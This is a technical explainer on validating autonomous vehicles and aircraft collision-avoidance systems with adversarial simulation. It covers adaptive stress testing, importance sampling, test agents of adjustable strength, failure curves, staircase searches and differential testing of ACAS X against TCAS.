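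In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. They counted a failure whenever the lead car came within 0.5 m of a pedestrian or of the car behind. They used the search to find 25 failures, and in all 25 the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. An engineer can't fix this by improving the car, because it had already stopped.

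Both crosswalk studies also used rougher penalties than the log-probability. They based them on the Mahalanobis distance, M, which measures how many standard deviations an action is from the expected one. If deviations follow a bell curve, the correct penalty is M²/2, but Corso and colleagues used M, and Koren and colleagues used log(1 + M). The table shows the penalties for two ways of departing from expected behaviour over four steps.

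| Deviations | M²/2 | M | log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4 standard deviations | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Four of 1 standard deviation | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Four small deviations are about 400 times as likely as one large one. A penalty of M is the same for both, and a penalty of log(1 + M) is lower for the single large deviation. A tester who wants to find the most likely failure should therefore base the penalty on the log-probability.

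### Counting only the car's mistakes, or rewarding variety

Corso and colleagues tried two fixes in separate experiments. One redefined failure, using the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to classify the car's driving at each time step as proper or improper. The test agent received the bonus for a collision only if the share of improper steps exceeded a set threshold.

The group trained an agent with each reward in a scene with one pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. In a typical one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the new reward, the car had driven improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving when the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

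The result depends on the values in the rules. Corso and colleagues assumed a response time of zero and required braking at 0.7 g. With those values, the car in the step-out example must be braking fully once a pedestrian in its path is within 9.0 m. If the pedestrian steps out at 15 m, controller B is still reacting when the gap falls below 9.0 m. It breaks the rule for almost half a second, so its collision can count as a failure. The replay with a 0.75 s reference driver discarded the same collision.

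The other repair was a reward for variety. The search compared the path of each new failure with those of the best failures it had already found, and paid a larger bonus the farther apart they were on average. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, this changed the 25 failures as follows:

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | With variety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
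| Pedestrian came too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car followed the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 now pointed to possible weaknesses in how the cars drove. But the variety reward ignores who is at fault, so the pedestrian still caused most of the failures. A large enough variety bonus can also outweigh the penalty for unlikely actions, and the search may then return rarer failures than before. Corso and colleagues left combining the two repairs to future work. With a combined reward, the search would look for different kinds of failure only among those in which the car had broken a rule.

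### From likely failures to a failure rate

Adaptive stress testing does not estimate how often a design will fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other individual failure. But there may be many others, and their probabilities add up. A million different failure paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, give a total failure rate of one in a thousand.

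To estimate a rate, the tester can let the traffic behave naturally most of the time, add a few adversarial moves, and correct the results for having added them. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, developed this method for highway driving. They used recordings of real drivers to estimate how often a driver in a given situation brakes, accelerates or changes lane. At each simulated second, the method does the following:

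1. For every possible move by each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the natural probability of the move by the estimated chance that the move will lead to a crash. The product is the move's *criticality*.
2. It adds up the criticality of each vehicle's moves and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If all the totals are zero, no vehicle is selected and the traffic behaves naturally.
3. It draws the selected vehicle's move from a mixture of natural and critical behaviour. All other vehicles behave naturally.

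The mixture is

q(u) = ε p(u) + (1 − ε) c(u),

where p(u) is the natural probability of move u, c(u) is its share of the vehicle's total criticality, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Each run then has a weight, which is the product of p(u)/q(u) over all the moves drawn from the mixture. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs. This technique is called importance sampling.

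Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in with a natural probability of 0.001, and the tested car crashes in 10% of cut-ins. The true rate is one crash in 10,000 runs. If the cut-in is the only critical move and ε is 0.5, the agent makes it in about half of the runs. In 10,000 runs, the tester sees about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate. This estimate is much more precise than one from natural traffic, where the tester would expect only one crash in the same number of runs.

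Because q(u) is never less than ε p(u), no move can have a weight above 1/ε, which is 2 in this example. But a run's weight is the product of its moves' weights, so the method works well only if it alters few moves. Feng and colleagues altered one or two moves in each 400 m test. Nearby vehicles made roughly 95 moves per test. If all of these had been drawn from such a mixture, the weight of a run could have reached 2⁹⁵, and a handful of runs would have dominated the estimate.

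They tested one controller built from standard driving formulas and another trained by reinforcement learning. The last two rows of the table show how many 400 m tests each controller needed before the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate.

| | Formula-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nearby vehicles' moves altered | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Miles per accident | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
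| Tests needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed with adversarial moves | 87,400 | 23,200 |

The method needed about 500 times fewer tests for the formula-based controller and 6,000 times fewer for the learned one. It also clearly distinguished the two controllers. The learned controller's accident rate was a third of the other's, even though it kept smaller gaps to other vehicles, so a tester who judged safety by following distance would have ranked them in the wrong order. The size of the reduction in tests is uncertain. When the group repeated the tests with three values of ε, the average number needed for the learned controller ranged from 2,270 to 9,400.

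The result depends on the weights. Before weighting, the learned controller crashed in 4.6% of the 400 m tests, almost 300,000 times its estimated rate in natural traffic. Weighting also needs enough runs to work. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may not converge to an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited, as it often is on a test track.

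### Crash rates on city streets

Feng and colleagues later trained the adversarial vehicles in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the approach to city driving, where a realistic model also has to include human error. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, then adjusted how often different errors occurred until the mix of crash types resembled real crash statistics.

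The group used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test track in Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about one crash every 330,000 miles. The estimate took around 3,500 laps. Liu and colleagues gave the system the true positions of other vehicles instead of sensor data, so the rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

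The laps also exposed a fault the group had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the system planned a new path and then became stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

This crash rate includes crashes in which the other driver was at fault. Autoware.Universe often failed to slow down for vehicles that ignored its right of way, and Liu and colleagues argue that it should have been more cautious. A tester who wants the rate of failures attributable to the tested system could replay each crash with a reference driver in place of that system and add up the weights of only the crashes that the reference driver avoids.

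### When the probability model is wrong

In adaptive stress testing, a model that misjudges how likely behaviours are will rank failures in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues say their model overestimated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes such mistakes rarer, but the simulator left out the effect of those alerts. Underestimating the likelihood of a common mistake is more dangerous, because it can rank an important failure below less important ones.

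A model that treats each time step as independent can underestimate the probability of a mistake. Suppose a driver looks away from the road 1% of the time, always for 3 s at a stretch, and the simulation uses half-second steps. The chance that the driver is looking away for all four steps of a given 2 s period is about 1 in 200. If the model sampled independently at each step whether the driver was looking, the chance would be 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. The model therefore has to keep track of whether a lapse is under way, as in the simulated traffic built by Liu and colleagues.

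Importance sampling relies on two models, and errors in them have different effects. One is a stand-in for the tested car, used to estimate the chance that a move leads to a crash because the tester usually doesn't know how the real car will react. If the stand-in is poor, the agent wastes runs on harmless moves, but the weights still correct the estimated crash rate. The natural part of the mixture also ensures that the agent sometimes makes moves that are safe with the stand-in but dangerous with the real car.

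The weights cannot correct an error in the model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes after a cut-in will be half the true rate. If a crash requires three separate moves, each twice as common as the model assumes, the estimate will be one eighth of the true rate. More runs only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Leaving a move out of the model is a worse error. Feng and colleagues took their probabilities from how often each move appeared in their recordings, so a move that no recorded driver made could never occur in the test.

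Testers can check the traffic model against real crashes. In the city simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. Liu and colleagues had already tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks. It also provides little information about how people behave around an automated car that brakes earlier or more often than they expect. For new kinds of aircraft, Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to build an accurate model, and testers have to rely on expert judgement.

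A tester can at least check how much the result depends on the doubtful numbers. If the simulator has recorded every move, the tester can recalculate the weights with a different traffic model without running new tests. If doubling the assumed frequency of cut-ins reverses the ranking of two designs, the tester needs better data on cut-ins before choosing between them.

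## Adjusting the test agent's strength and reading the failure curve

A tester who penalises unlikely behaviour must decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the reward for causing a failure. By varying a number like this weight, the tester can make the same agent weak, moderate or strong. Running each design at several settings gives points on its failure curve.

### One agent with an intensity setting

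*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ExamPPO, a test agent with a single adjustable setting, α, which runs from 0 to π/2 (0° to 90°). The agent is a car that meets the tested car at a junction without traffic lights. At each step it slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It receives α as an input, along with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so one trained network can behave differently at different settings.

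The setting also changes the reward, which at each step is

r = sin(α) × obstruction + cos(α) × progress + w₁ × penalty + w₂ × collision,

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The obstruction term pays the agent for slowing or stopping the tested car, for braking hard within 6 m of it, and for sitting in its path less than 15 m ahead. It also discourages the agent from getting dangerously close. The progress term pays the agent for driving at a reasonable speed and costs it 0.5 whenever it drops below 1 m/s. The penalty applies when the agent leaves the road, which probably matters little because the agent controls only its speed.

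As α rises, the sine grows and the cosine shrinks, so the agent gradually shifts from making its own journey to obstructing the other car. The collision term changes abruptly, from −1 up to 27° to +1 above that, so the agent avoids crashes at low settings and seeks them at high ones.

Guo and colleagues trained the agent at five settings, Q1 to Q5, and tested three driving policies. One was rule-based, and the other two were trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One of the PPO policies, RecurrentPPO, also had a memory of earlier moments. A policy failed if the agent had entered the junction first and the policy neither yielded nor reduced the risk.

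| Setting | Weight on obstruction | Weight on progress | Collision term | Rule-based fails | PPO fails | RecurrentPPO fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (9°) | 0.16 | 0.99 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Q2 (27°) | 0.45 | 0.89 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Q3 (45°) | 0.71 | 0.71 | +1 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| Q4 (63°) | 0.89 | 0.45 | +1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Q5 (81°) | 0.99 | 0.16 | +1 | 98% | 96% | 100% |

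The test is saturated at Q4 and Q5. At Q1 and Q2 it clearly separates RecurrentPPO from the rule-based and PPO policies, but not those two from each other. Only Q3 could rank all three, and the differences there may be due to chance, since the rates are all even percentages, which suggests 50 runs each. The most useful settings for comparing the rule-based and PPO policies probably lie between Q3 and Q4, where the agent had no training.

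The rule-based policy failed less often than RecurrentPPO at all three settings. It completed 72% of its journeys at Q3, compared with 66% for RecurrentPPO, and nearly all of them at Q1 and Q2. Guo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that RecurrentPPO was the most robust of the three policies, partly because of its completion rate at Q3. PPO never failed at Q1 or Q2, but it completed only 62% and 46% of its journeys there, so it avoided failure partly by not getting through the junction.

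The same setting can also produce different failure rates in different scenarios. At Q4, the rule-based policy failed in every run at the junction, in 40% of runs on a highway and in 18% where two roads merged. Results can differ even at the junction, where a separate experiment with a PPO policy at Q3 gave a failure rate of 70% rather than 44%. A tester therefore has to report the trained agent and the scenario along with the setting. The tester also needs to replay the failures with a reference driver, because at Q5 the agent could come almost to a stop in the tested car's lane.

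### Agents with goals of their own

In ExamPPO, the agent's interest in its own progress fades as the setting rises. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier kept that interest constant and added a variable reward for causing failures:

r = personal reward + α × adversarial reward.

In the driving experiment, the personal reward encouraged each test agent to stay near the centre of the road and reach its destination quickly. The agent received the adversarial reward if the tested car crashed or arrived very late. The table shows how often a rule-based car and a single test agent failed over 1,000 runs.

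| Test agent's reward | Tested car fails | Test agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both, basic training | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, improved training | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The purely adversarial agent rammed the tested car. With both rewards and the improved training, the agent avoided failing itself in most of the tested car's failures that it caused. In one case, the tested car hit a rock while the agent touched nothing.

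The improved training spread the adversarial reward over the moments when the agent was close to the tested car, and kept examples of rare failures separate so the agent could learn from them more often. When several agents were present, it reran each failure with fewer of them to find out which had contributed. These changes raised the failure rate from 5.4% to 78.1% with the same two rewards, so a reward weight on its own doesn't measure strength. Wachi compared training methods, not values of α, and tested only one driving design, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing α would separate good designs from bad ones.

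*Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026), from Auckland University of Technology, describes a framework that has a strength setting but doesn't train a network. It models a highway lane change as a leader-follower game. The tested car leads by committing to a lane change and an acceleration. A car behind it in the target lane sees this and chooses the acceleration with the highest payoff, looking one time step ahead. The payoff rewards blocking and delay but always penalises collisions severely.

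An aggressiveness setting, α, runs from 0 to 50 and has two alternative definitions. In one, it controls how hard the rear car accelerates to block, through the reward

(1 − α/50) × comfort + (α/50) × obstruction.

In the other, it controls how early the blocking starts. The rear car begins to match the tested car's speed when the gap between them is less than a base distance plus α metres. With the suggested base of 20 m, this threshold ranges from 20 to 70 m.

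The group ran 100 simulations at each of 11 settings. Under both definitions, the tested car completed fewer lane changes as α rose, and the successful ones took longer. Every failure was a timeout in which the cautious tested car never found a safe moment to change lanes, so the test measured how well the car got through traffic, not how well it avoided crashes.

The second definition had a weaker test than the first. The rear car always started 10 m behind the tested car, which is within the blocking distance even at α = 0. Changing α could therefore hardly affect when the blocking began, and most of its effect probably came from other parts of the payoff that also depend on α. Wang and colleagues in Auckland tested only one driving design, so their results do not show whether the framework can distinguish between designs.

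### Blending two trained agents

A tester who wants many settings can also train just two agents and mix them. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, started from a model of recorded traffic and trained one copy to favour attacks and another to favour realism. They then averaged the internal parameters of the two networks:

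θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_realistic + λ θ_adversarial.

Here θ is a network's parameters, and λ can be set to any value from 0 to 1 without further training. This works because both copies come from the same network and remain similar enough that averaging their parameters produces a network that still works.

Nie and colleagues reported results at three settings. Against a car that replayed a recorded path, the share of successful attacks rose from 16% to 50% to 76%. Against a learned driving policy that could react, it rose from 11% to 14% to 28%. The gap between the two was 5 percentage points at the lowest setting and 48 at the highest. A car that cannot react is a useful stand-in for a deliberately poor design, but it is easy to distinguish from one that can react.

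### Giving the agent only part of the control

Instead of changing what the agent wants, a tester can limit how much of the scenario it controls. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, described two ways to do this, both governed by a number α between 0 and 1:

- **Takeover:** at each step, the adversary chooses the action with probability α. Otherwise the normal action goes ahead.
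- **Blending:** every action is a mixture, (1 − α) × normal action + α × adversary's action.

Tessler and colleagues used takeover and blending to train simulated robots, with the adversary interfering in the robot's own movements. Takeover resembles a sudden push, and blending a constant force such as extra weight. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.1. For takeover, a one-legged hopping robot did best when trained with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Takeover at 0.1 made results worse on a pole-balancing task, and they suggested that the adversary may have been too strong for the controller to learn the task.

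A tester can apply the same idea to the surroundings. Suppose a pedestrian normally walks at 1.4 m/s, the adversary's action is to make the pedestrian sprint at 6 m/s, and each run has 20 decisions. With takeover at α = 0.1, the adversary makes two decisions per run on average and none in 12% of runs, but each can be a full sprint. With blending at α = 0.1, the pedestrian always moves at about 1.9 m/s. The two methods therefore need separate strength scales.

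*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another option, in which the adversary changes each action by a limited amount. The paper applies these changes to the tested system's actions, but a tester could apply them to another vehicle's acceleration and state the strength in physical units, such as 0.5 m/s².

An advantage of partial control over a reward weight is that the best possible adversary never gets weaker as its share of control, α, rises, because it can use the extra share to repeat the normal action. A trained agent may still fall short of the best possible adversary.

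### Choosing the levels

Before running a comparison, the tester needs a range of strengths that covers the interesting part of the failure curve. Researchers who test image classifiers faced this problem earlier. Their test agent is a program that distorts a picture until the classifier mislabels it, and the agent's strength is the largest distortion allowed.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) warned that testing too narrow a range of distortion sizes can reverse the conclusions. It advised testers to calibrate the range against classifiers trained on distorted images. Small distortions are enough to defeat an ordinary classifier, so a range based on one would leave out the larger distortions needed to compare more robust classifiers.

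*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the source of this advice, sets the minimum at the largest distortion that keeps a specially trained classifier's accuracy within 3 points of the 87% it achieves on clean images. The maximum is the smallest distortion that either pushes its accuracy below 25% or makes the image confusing to people. The paper doubles the distortion at each step between these limits and keeps six sizes for the final test. For an attack that adds a striped noise pattern, the range was 6.25 to 3,200.

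They also showed why the range matters. A classifier trained against one kind of distortion seemed to resist another kind, image warping, when the warping was slight, but its accuracy collapsed when the warping was larger.

A driving tester can adapt these rules by replacing the specially trained classifier with the best available design. The lowest level is the strongest agent that barely raises this design's failure rate above its rate in ordinary traffic. The highest is the weakest agent that makes the design fail three-quarters of the time, or that a reference driver cannot survive. The reference-driver condition serves the same purpose as the limit on confusing images, since the tester learns little about the design from failures beyond that point.

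### A sweep in which two curves cross

With the range settled, the tester can run a sweep:

1. Choose at least five levels across the range.
2. Fix one test agent and one set of starting states for all designs.
3. Run every design at every level, in random order, including levels where the result seems obvious.
4. Plot each design's failure rate against strength, with error bars, and plot attributable failures separately.
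5. Add levels wherever the curves are steep or close together.

Testing every design at every level matters because designs that look alike against a strong agent can differ against a weak one. At Q4 and Q5, RecurrentPPO failed about as often as the other two policies, and only the runs at Q1 and Q2 showed that it also failed often against weak agents.

Take two new designs, D and E, whose failure curves follow the logistic formula. D has b = 5 and a steepness of 1, so its failure rate rises gradually. E has b = 4.5 and a steepness of 3, so its failure rate stays low at first and then rises sharply.

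| Strength | D fails | E fails | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.003% | E |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.06% | E |
| 3 | 11.9% | 1.1% | E |
| 4 | 26.9% | 18.2% | E |
| 5 | 50.0% | 81.8% | D |
| 6 | 73.1% | 98.9% | D |
| 7 | 88.1% | 99.9% | D |

The curves cross where 1 × (s − 5) = 3 × (s − 4.5), which gives s = 4.25. At that strength, both designs fail 32% of their runs. A tester who used only strength 3 would choose E, and one who used only strength 5 would choose D. To confirm the crossing, the tester needs a clear difference on both sides of it, which by the earlier formula takes about 80 runs per design at strength 3 and about 30 at strength 5.

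Failure curves also cross in real data. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting a classifier's errors against the size of the distortion instead of reporting them at only one size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plotted these curves for several training methods. With very small distortions, a classifier trained on attacked images made errors on 38% of pictures, compared with 43% for one trained with a method called robust loss. At four times the distortion, the figures were 68% and 57%, and at eight times they were 92% and 73%. Yet 12 of the 22 recent papers they surveyed reported only one distortion size.

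Risse and colleagues also proved that two such curves can cross any number of times. Two logistic curves with different steepness cross only once, so a tester who fits logistic curves to results at a few strength levels assumes that the actual curves cross no more than once.

### Finding the half-failure point with a staircase

A full sweep takes many runs. In hearing research, *Psychophysical measurements in children* estimates that an accurate curve may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. A tester who needs only the strength at which a design fails half the time can use a *staircase*, which raises or lowers the strength after each run according to the result.

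*PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing tests, describes the simplest adjustment rule, which goes back to Georg von Békésy. Adapted to safety testing, the rule is to raise the strength by one step whenever the design survives and lower it by one step whenever the design fails. The strength tends to move toward the half-failure point, because failures are more common above it and survivals are more common below it.

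The search usually starts with large steps and then reduces them. In *Vibration perception threshold assessments*, a study of people's sensitivity to vibration, the step shrank after the second reversal (a change of direction), and most searches stopped after eight. With the same rules, a search on design D might test these strengths, where F marks a failure:

2, 3, 4, 5, 6F, 5F, 4, 4.5, 5F, 4.5, 5, 5.5F, 5F, 4.5, 5, 5.5F, 5

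The search takes 17 runs. The average strength at the last six reversals is 5.0, D's true half-failure point, although a real search would rarely be so exact. The tester should repeat the search from different starting strengths and check that the results agree.

A tester can aim for a failure rate other than one half by using unequal steps. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes this as the weighted up-down method. For a target failure rate p, the step down after a failure must be (1 − p)/p times the step up after a survival, so a target of 10% needs downward steps nine times as large. A search with that target would settle near 2.8 for design D and 3.8 for design E, so E would look better, even though D has the higher half-failure point (5.0, against 4.5 for E).

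If a design never reaches the target failure rate, a staircase search runs to the top of the scale, as it would for the rule-based policy in the merging scenario, where failures never exceeded 18%. If the failure rate falls and then rises again as strength increases, more than one strength may match the target, and the one the search finds can depend on where it starts.

Some driving tests already adapt the test agents' strength. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that combines real and simulated vehicles, makes surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car copes well. Because this makes the failure rates of different designs more similar, the tester has to compare designs by the agent strength each one reached.

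Guo and colleagues raise the intensity step by step until the tested car fails a criterion, and treat that point as its limit. If one failure ends the test, the result depends on the number of runs. A design that fails only 2% of the time at the lowest intensity has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs, and would then appear to have no robustness. A staircase avoids this by continuing after a failure.

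### What each summary hides

The ExamPPO results show how much a summary can leave out. The half-failure point in the table below is interpolated linearly between the measured levels, with Q1 counted as 1 and Q5 as 5.

| | Rule-based | PPO | RecurrentPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-failure point | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Average failure rate over the five levels | 45% | 48% | 60% |
| Failure rate at Q1 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

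The three designs have almost the same half-failure point, although RecurrentPPO fails in 40% of runs against the weakest agent and the other two never do. A threshold doesn't show how a design behaves at other strengths. Developers can also start optimizing for a threshold once it is well known. Risse and colleagues found that some classifiers' curves changed slope near the distortion size used in training, which may mean that they had adapted specifically to that size.

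The area under the failure curve, divided by the width of the range, is the average failure rate. This average uses every strength level, and it shows that something is wrong with RecurrentPPO, but not at which strengths. It also depends on the range. From strength 0 to 5, D averages 13.7% and E averages 11.3%, so E looks better. From 0 to 10, D looks better because it averages 50% and E averages 55%.

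The spacing of the levels also matters if the tester averages the measured points directly. Over levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, D averages 19.1% and E 20.2%. Adding a level at 3.5 changes the averages to 18.9% and 17.6%, which reverses the ranking. Kang and colleagues calculate their score by adding up a classifier's accuracy at six distortion sizes and dividing the sum by the total for specially trained classifiers. They similarly warn that too many or too few sizes in one part of the range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak.

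The full curve avoids these problems but still combines different scenarios. A design that fails every left turn and passes every right turn has the same 50% failure rate as one that fails half of each. The engineer would repair the two designs differently, so the tester should also plot a separate curve for each group of scenarios. A failure curve also doesn't show how often each strength occurs on real roads. If almost all real encounters are weaker than 4.25, E will have fewer failures in service than D, even though D has the higher half-failure point.

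## Rewarding the test agent for differences between designs

Hard limits, penalties and strength settings restrain an agent whose goal is to make one design fail. A tester can instead change that goal by rewarding the agent only when the system under test fails and a second design, the comparison system, survives. The agent gets no reward for a scenario that defeats both, so it has no incentive to overwhelm them.

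Suppose controller B is the system under test and controller A is the comparison system. If the pedestrian steps out closer than 11.2 m, both cars hit the pedestrian, and beyond 20.1 m both stop in time. The agent earns a reward only between those distances, where A and B produce different outcomes. The tester doesn't have to work out a minimum step-out distance first. Replaying collisions with a reference driver applies a similar rule, but only after the search has used up its runs.

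### Searching two simulators at once

Lee and colleagues added this goal to the search they had used on ACAS X, calling the result differential adaptive stress testing. It can help a developer choose between two candidate systems, or check whether a new version fails where the old one did not. A tester could also search for failures of one system alone and replay them on the other, but that search would not account for how the other system behaves.

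The method runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other contains the comparison system. At each time step, the search chooses one random seed and gives it to both copies. The simulated pilots therefore act the same way in both copies until the two systems give different advice. After that, the aircraft follow different paths, and the same seed can make the pilots act differently.

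The reward has five terms:

- R if the system under test fails
- −d₁ if the system under test survives, where d₁ is its miss distance
- −R if the comparison system fails
- d₂ if the comparison system survives, where d₂ is its miss distance
- the log-probabilities of the actions in both copies, at every step before the end.

Leaving out the log-probabilities, the four possible outcomes earn:

| System under test | Comparison system | Reward |
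|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | R + d₂ |
| Survives | Survives | d₂ − d₁ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Survives | Fails | −R − d₁ |

If neither system fails, the reward is higher when the system under test came closer to failing than the comparison system did. This steers the search towards encounters that only the comparison system handles well.

Because of the d₂ term, this search can improve on a failure not only by finding a likelier one, as the single-system search could, but also by increasing the comparison system's miss distance. If the simulator measures distance in feet, an extra 10 ft adds as much reward as making the two paths jointly about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. The search may therefore return a rare encounter that the comparison system survives easily rather than a more common one that it barely survives. A tester could prevent this by giving a fixed bonus whenever only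 the system under test fails.

### Where ACAS X and TCAS each did worse

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for near mid-air collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. They then repeated the experiment with the two systems swapped. From each starting state, the search made 3,000 passes through its tree of seeds and returned the ten paths with the highest reward.

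| Failure sought | Paths returned | Paths with the failure | Starting states they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS survives | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X survives | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft were approaching each other's altitude, both at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed them to level off, but they could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back toward each other. TCAS gave no instructions in this encounter, and the aircraft avoided a near-collision. In another failure, one aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting the pilots earlier.

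ACAS X is designed to allow late alerts so that it can avoid unnecessary ones. In one large set of simulated encounters, it alerted 52% less often than TCAS. But a late alert leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

TCAS had different problems. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so following the instructions brought them closer together. It then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and they nearly collided at a third crossing. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to the nearest 25 ft, and ACAS X uses a more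 accurate method.

Chance may also have contributed to some of these differences, since the pilots can act differently in the two copies once the systems diverge. A tester could check this by rerunning each encounter from the moment of divergence with many new seeds. If the comparison system then fails almost as often as the system under test, the original difference was mostly due to chance.

### How much the counts prove

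The search found 39 failing paths for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that this agreed with earlier random simulations, but the path counts alone are weak evidence of a difference between the systems. Even if all 67 paths were independent, two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

The paths are also not independent. Paths from the same starting state come from a single search, which concentrates on choices that have already scored well, so several may be variations on one encounter. Counting starting states avoids this problem. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is borderline evidence that the search finds TCAS failures more easily.

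Other studies show how much a count can shrink when similar failures are grouped. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for starting states in which a trained agent scored lower than a second agent. In a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, they found an average of 3,752 such states. These fell into only 58 cells of a grid of starting states, and the agent's behaviour in them formed three or four patterns.

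A tester can group the failures before counting them. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, treats two failures as duplicates if the vehicles' relative positions and speeds were nearly the same over the eight steps before the collision. A tester can also keep every run and account for the grouping in the error bars. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related runs. For the aircraft, each group would be one starting state with all its paths.

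Much stronger evidence comes from random simulations that Lee and colleagues report in the same paper. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran these simulations with the same versions of ACAS X and TCAS that were used in the differential search.

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
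| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The LLCEM traffic model also supplied the starting states for the search. If every encounter in that set has equal weight, the rates correspond to about 1,300 near-collisions with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS X, a difference far too large to be chance.

The random simulations and the search answer different questions. Encounters in which both systems fail cancel out of the difference between their failure rates, which leaves

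rate(TCAS) − rate(ACAS X) = P(only TCAS fails) − P(only ACAS X fails).

In the LLCEM set, the left side is 0.44 per 10,000 encounters. The two probabilities on the right could be 0.44 and 0, or 1.44 and 1.00, and the overall rates would be consistent with either pair. The differential search produced examples of both kinds of failure, so a developer can try to fix the cases where the newer system does worse. To estimate the two probabilities, a tester would have to run both systems on the same random encounters and count each kind of failure separately.

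### Regret in the training of learning agents

Researchers developed a similar reward for a different problem, which was getting a program to create training tasks of suitable difficulty for a learning agent. If they rewarded the program whenever the learner did badly, it could create impossible tasks, such as a maze with its goal walled off, and the learner gained nothing from them.

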